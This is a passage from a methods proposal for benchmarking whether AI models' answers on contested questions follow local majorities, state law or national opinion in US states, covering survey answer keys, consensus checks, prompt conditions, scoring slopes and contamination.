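| Nation differs | Abortion in Arkansas | No | No | Yes |
| Region differs | Same-sex marriage in Mississippi | No | Yes | Yes |

Testing one state isn't enough to distinguish whether a model follows the local majority, state law, or the national majority. A yes for Texas could reflect the views of Texans or of Americans in general, and a no for Arkansas could reflect the views of Arkansans or state law. Testing both states separates the three possibilities. A model that follows local majorities would answer yes for Texas and no for Arkansas, one that follows state law would answer no for both, and one that follows the national majority would answer yes for both.

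A model that answers yes to every question would also appear to follow the national majority, and so would one that always gives the liberal answer, because the national majority takes the liberal side in every row. The test therefore needs questions on which most Americans take the conservative side, such as the death penalty, and questions worded so that the expected answer is no.

Some of these examples are weak because the state may have no clear majority for a model to follow. PRRI describes 15 states as divided on abortion. Pew's figure for Arkansas is 41% in favour, which is below half even after allowing for a margin of 7.3 points, but PRRI's figure of 46% is too close to half to show a clear majority. The same is true of the 47% support for same-sex marriage in Mississippi. To fill the last row properly, testers may need smaller places, such as a county where most people oppose something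 that state law and most Americans accept.

Testers must also word questions so that the three targets can lead to different answers. "Should abortion be legal in Texas?" meets this requirement, but "Is abortion legal in Texas?" does not, because it has one correct answer whichever target a model follows. Testers should still ask the factual questions in separate conversations, because a model cannot follow the law or local opinion without accurate information about it.

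### Recording what the law says

A legal answer key needs dates and exact definitions. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked two models for three income limits for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and its related programme for children. Only the name of the state changed between prompts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right limit for pregnant women and infants 48 to 68% of the time, but for parents only 21 to 28% of the time.

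A model can give another state's figure without confusing the two states. For 37 of the 153 limits, Claude consistently gave a wrong figure that matched another state's limit, and GPT did so for 47. But many of these figures had also been correct for the right state in an earlier year, or were its current limit calculated differently. For example, Claude's answer for parents in Oklahoma, 41% of the federal poverty level, was Iowa's current limit but also Oklahoma's in 2018. After Feng excluded such cases, 10 remained for Claude and 25 for GPT.

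A test of moral questions could go wrong in the same way. A model that treats abortion as legal in Texas agrees with most Texans and most Americans, but it may have learned the law from before *Dobbs*. Testers should record earlier versions of each law and ask the model what the current law is before concluding that the model is following public opinion.

### Letting a community choose the questions

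A test built only from national surveys would miss local disputes, such as one over Sunday hunting. CIVIQ, the benchmark that Johnson and colleagues have planned for Black Americans, shows how a community could supply its own questions. It follows the method of KorNAT, a benchmark for South Korea.

The researchers plan to collect topics from Black news outlets such as The Root and Blavity, and to add long-running disputes such as reparations. A language model will draft questions from articles on each topic, and Black survey editors will revise them twice. The survey should have 4,000 questions about values and 6,000 about history and other common knowledge, and more than 6,000 respondents should each answer a small part of it. A regional test could use local newspapers and council minutes as sources.

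CIVIQ's separation of values from knowledge is worth copying. Knowledge questions have right answers, and Johnson and colleagues set a pass mark of 70%, taken from exams at historically Black colleges. Their values score, the average share of respondents who chose the same answer as the model, is harder to interpret. A score above 0.5 is meant to show that the model agrees with the majority. But on KorNAT's five-point questions, Koreans' answers were so spread out that a model choosing the most common answer every time would have scored only 0.450. Grouping the answers into disagree, neutral and agree raised the maximum to 0.626. Testers should therefore report a score as a share of the highest one possible for that region. Otherwise, a model could seem poorly aligned with a divided region even if it always chose the most common answer.

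CIVIQ also has no answer key for the law or for the country as a whole. A high score would show that a model's answers suit Black Americans, but not whether the model was following their views or those of a national majority that happened to agree.

### Checking that a region shares a norm

A view held by a local majority is a norm only if people also expect something of one another. Anthropologists use cultural consensus theory to check whether a group shares such an understanding. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, explain the idea with tennis. Players agree about the rules because they know the same answers, while people who have never played have to guess, so they agree less. Researchers can therefore use agreement to work out who knows the culture and what its answers are, without knowing those answers in advance.

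Suppose that one person knows a share *D*ᵢ of the answers and another knows *D*ⱼ, and that both guess the rest from *L* options. The chance that they give the same answer is

$$P(\text{match})=D_iD_j+\frac{1-D_iD_j}{L}$$

Two people who each know 70% of the answers to a set of yes/no questions will give the same answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for two people who know nothing. Researchers use this relationship to estimate how much each person knows from how often each pair of people agrees. They then give more weight to people who know more when they estimate the group's answers.

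Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who had answered 40 general knowledge questions. Their estimates of how much each student knew had a correlation of 0.93 with estimates based on the real answer key, and they recovered the right answer to 39 questions. They missed the other one because the method finds what a group believes, and most students wrongly thought that the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton.

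The most useful part of the theory for a regional test is its first step, which checks the assumption that everyone in the group shares one set of answers. Researchers do this with factor analysis, which looks for underlying patterns in who agrees with whom. If the strongest pattern explains at least three times as much as the next, they usually conclude that the group shares one view. A region with two opposed camps will fail this check because the second pattern will be too strong.

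Many regions may fail the test for a shared view. Schuster, Brewis and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank*, interviewed 392 Palestinians in seven regions about women's rights and violence against women. The ratio for the whole sample was 2.4, too low to count as a single shared view. Only two of the seven regions passed, East Jerusalem at 3.7 and Nablus at 3.3. Villages and women also passed as groups, while cities, refugee camps and men did not. Even in the groups that passed, people agreed only weakly.

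The other five regions had no local norm for an assistant to follow. When a region fails the check, testers should compare the model with the region's opinion distribution instead of a local norm.

The check needs fairly little data, since Schuster and colleagues aimed for about 30 people per group and asked each of them 60 questions. The theory covers shared beliefs, not personal preferences, so "Would people here disapprove of a mother who let her nine-year-old walk home alone?" suits it better than "Do you disapprove?" Testers should also run the check on the whole country before each region, much as *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* did with a full sample and then its urban and rural parts. If the country shares one view, each region will probably pass too, even though none of them has a norm of its own.

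A similar comparison can show whether models make a place look more united than it is. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, had ten models answer the World Values Survey for ten countries, with six prompts per model, and treated the results as 60 respondents from each country. On religious values, the models' shared answers matched people's on 80 to 100% of the questions, but the models agreed with each other more than people did. Similar training may partly explain this, since the method treats differences between models as differences between people. The researchers suggest extending the method to groups within a country.

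### What to tell the model about the user

The proposal has five conditions. The request stays the same in all of them.

| Condition | What the prompt reveals | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No location | Nothing about the user | The default answer |
| Stated location | "I live in Arkansas." | Adaptation to a place the user names |
| Implied location | The user mentions a doctor's appointment in Little Rock | Adaptation to a place the model has to infer |
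| Party only | "I'm a Republican." | How far a state's effect resembles a party's |
| Wrong location | "I live in Vermont", scored against Arkansas | How well answers fit Arkansas without adaptation |

A regional test can ask each question with no location, with the correct location, and with a wrong one. The first two versions resemble INDICA's two tasks, which withhold or name the region, and the third is the control. Suppose 70% of a model's answers match the Arkansas majority when the prompt says the user lives in Arkansas. The model appears to be adapting to the region. But if 68% still match the Arkansas majority when the prompt says the user lives in Vermont, naming Arkansas made almost no difference. A test that already covers both states needs no extra prompts for the control, because testers can score the model's answers for Vermont against Arkansas's majorities.

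The test includes the party condition because a model may treat a state's name as a hint about politics, as GPT-4 seems to have done with Florida's history curriculum. Questions about abortion alone would not reveal this in Utah, because 36% of Utahns support legal abortion and PRRI found almost the same support, 38%, among Republicans nationally. Laws against anti-LGBTQ discrimination would be a better test, because Utahns support them more than Americans in general do. If "I live in Utah" and "I'm a Republican" both lower a model's support for these laws, the model is probably relying on Utah's political reputation.

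### Two kinds of request, repeated

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score but may not predict the replies users see, so each question also needs a conversational version. For abortion, a user might write that her state is about to vote on the issue and her family is divided, then ask what the assistant thinks. Raters then sort each reply by whether it supports one side, supports the other, presents both, or declines to answer. People should check a sample of the sorting, even if a language model does most of it.

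Testers should report the last two groups separately instead of dropping them. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to be even-handed on contested questions, so replies that present both sides may be common. A model that presents both sides in every state follows none of the three targets, and dropping its replies would hide that result.

Testers should also ask the model directly what percentage of people in each state would say yes. This measures the model's knowledge, and in the study by Gong and colleagues it worked better than having the model play a resident.

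A regional test needs more than one answer per prompt, because a model's answers can vary. When Feng asked every question twice, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same figure both times on 93% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 77%. The formula for sampling error applies to models as well. If a model answers yes half the time, the standard error is 11 percentage points with 20 answers and 2.5 with 400.

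Averaging over questions reduces the number of repeats needed for each one. With 12 states, 40 questions, two location conditions, two kinds of request and 20 repeats, the test needs 38,400 answers. The standard error of a state's average over the 40 questions is then less than two points for each combination of location condition and kind of request. More repeats make the estimate of the model's answers more precise, but they don't reduce error in the survey.

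### Distance to each target

The simplest score is the share of answers that match each target. It should exclude questions on which all three targets agree. If the remaining questions are divided equally among the other three patterns, and "yes" and "no" are each the odd answer out half the time, four simple models would score as follows.

| Model | Matches local majority | Matches law | Matches national majority |
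|---|---|---|---|
| Follows local majorities | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| Follows the law | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Follows the national majority | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Always says yes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A real model will probably follow different standards on different subjects. For example, it may follow the law on cannabis but the national majority on marriage. Testers should therefore report scores by subject as well as overall.

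Testers can use the share of matching answers to compare local opinion, national opinion and the law. For local and national opinion, they can also report the Wasserstein distance between opinion distributions, but this measure doesn't work for the law, which has no distribution.

The test should also report the region with the largest error, although chance affects this figure more than the others. If a model knew the true opinion in all 50 states, but each survey figure had a standard error of 3.3 points, its largest measured error on a single question would still be about eight points. Testers should average the errors over many questions before naming a worst-served state, then check the result against a second survey.

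### The slope across states

A model can make small errors in every state and still miss most of the difference between them. To measure this, testers can plot the model's estimate for each state against the survey's and fit a straight line. If *x* is the survey figure for state *s* and *m* is the model's estimate, the slope of the line is

$$b=\frac{\sum_s (x_s-\bar{x})(m_s-\bar{m})}{\sum_s (x_s-\bar{x})^2}$$

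A slope of 1 means that the model's estimates rise by one point, on average, for each one-point rise in the survey. A slope below 1 suggests that the model flattens regional differences, and a slope above 1 suggests that it exaggerates them. Here are four invented models and four states.

| Source | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Slope | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
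| Survey | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | | | |
| Flattened | 49% | 53% | 57% | 61% | 0.4 | 6 points | 9 points |
| Exaggerated | 25% | 45% | 65% | 85% | 2 | 10 points | 15 points |
| Too high | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 1 | 15 points | 15 points |
| Uneven | 50% | 30% | 70% | 70% | 1 | 10 points | 20 points |

The survey figures differ from their average of 55 by −15, −5, 5 and 15 points. The flattened model's estimates differ from their average by −6, −2, 2 and 6. The products of the paired differences add up to 200, and the squares of the survey's differences add up to 500, so the slope is 200 ÷ 500, or 0.4.

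The slope is useful only alongside the errors. Two of the four models have a perfect slope, but one is 15 points too high in every state and the other is off by 20 points in State 2. The flattened model has the smallest average error of the four.

Models may understate or exaggerate the differences between groups. Those that Eriksson and colleagues tested understated the differences between countries. But in *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025), all the models predicted larger differences between Democrats and Republicans than a national survey found. A model that treats each state as a stand-in for a party could therefore exaggerate the differences between states.

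A slope below 1 isn't always a fault. *Same Place, Different Answer* (Shah, Joshi and Joshi, 2026) asked models to estimate the populations of small census areas in and around Chicago. When one area had ten times as many people as another, GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates differed only about fourfold. The paper calls this a sound response to uncertainty, much like partial pooling.

To check whether a model has pulled its estimates too close together, they reverse the fit, predicting the true figures from the model's estimates. If this reverse slope is above 1, the real differences are larger than the estimates imply. GPT-6.1 Sol's was 0.63, so its estimates still varied too much, given how weakly they tracked the true figures. In the table, the flattened model's reverse slope is 2.5, so widening its differences would improve its estimates. The uneven model's is 0.45, so its estimates would be more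 accurate if they were closer together, even though its ordinary slope is perfect.

Errors in the survey also change the slope. Random error spreads the survey figures out, which makes the line flatter:

$$\text{expected slope of a perfect model}=\frac{\text{true variance}}{\text{observed variance}}$$

If the true standard deviation between states is 10 points and the survey's standard error is 3.3, a perfect model gets a slope of about 0.9. On the earlier question, where the true standard deviation was only 2.3 points, it would get 0.32 and appear to flatten the differences between states badly. Testers can correct for this by dividing the measured slope by the slope a perfect model would get, but on questions where states barely differ the correction is too uncertain to be useful.

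Estimates from multilevel regression and poststratification have the opposite problem, because the method may already have smoothed away local differences. *How Low Can You Go?* (2026) compared such estimates of union membership in 81 counties with figures from a large government survey. On average, the estimates differed from their state's average by 1.4 points and the survey's figures differed by 3.7, though some of the 3.7 is sampling error. If the method smooths too much, an accurate AI model will seem to exaggerate local differences.

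### Choosing the boundaries

Larger regions give more precise figures but hide more of the differences within them. In Pew Research Center's 2023–24 survey, the margin of error is under two points for each of the four census regions, 2.4 to 8.1 points for states, and 3.0 to 9.4 points for the metropolitan areas it lists. States are a reasonable starting point because they also have their own laws. Where samples are large enough, testers can split a state into urban and rural parts or compare religious communities within it.

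Testers could also group people by their answers. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) extends consensus theory to find several shared views within one sample. If the people who share a view live all over the country, region is the wrong way to group them.

The name of an area can also affect a model's answer. Census tracts are divided into block groups, but some tracts contain only one, so both names refer to the same place. When Shah and colleagues called such a place a block group instead of a tract, the models' population estimates were 17 to 29% lower. A model's answers for Austin and Travis County, which contains most of the city, might likewise differ by more than the two places do. Asking about some regions under more than one name would reveal this.

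The same study suggests a check that needs no survey. The block groups in a tract must add up to the tract's population, but GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates missed by a median of 12.0% and Grok 4.7's by 12.6%, about twice what random variation in their answers would produce. For opinions, a model's state estimates, weighted by population, should equal its own national estimate:

$$\hat{m}_{\text{nation}}=\sum_s w_s\,\hat{m}_s$$

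Suppose a country consists of two equally populous states, and a model estimates support at 65% in one and 45% in the other. If it estimates national support at 60% instead of 55%, at least one of the three figures must be wrong. But consistent estimates prove little, because a model that gave 55% for the country and for both states would also be consistent.

### Contamination and old surveys

Pollsters publish their state figures, so a model's training data may include the results it is tested on. A model that has memorized a survey can report what people in the state said, but it may be unable to predict their answers to questions they haven't been asked. To measure more than memorization, testers need surveys conducted after the model's training data ends, or new questions that they keep private. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the new ones, it is probably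 relying on memorized results.

Exact matches with published figures are another possible sign of memorization. Shah and colleagues compared each model estimate with four published figures for the same area, and found only one exact match among 119 areas for their two main models. On abortion, PRRI's and Pew's figures for Wyoming differ by ten points. A model that repeatedly gave one pollster's exact figures for states where pollsters disagree this much would probably be reproducing memorized figures.

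Answers can go out of date even when the questions are kept private. According to PRRI, support for legal abortion fell from 62% to 57% among white Catholics and from 69% to 65% among independents between 2024 and 2025. Among Americans aged 65 and over, it rose from 47% in 2010 to 60% in 2025. A model with newer information than the survey could lose points for being right. Testers should therefore record the date of every survey and law beside the end date of the model's training data. Before comparing a new model with an earlier one, they should update old figures and score both models against the same ones. Otherwise, a change in the score could come from a change in public opinion instead of the model.
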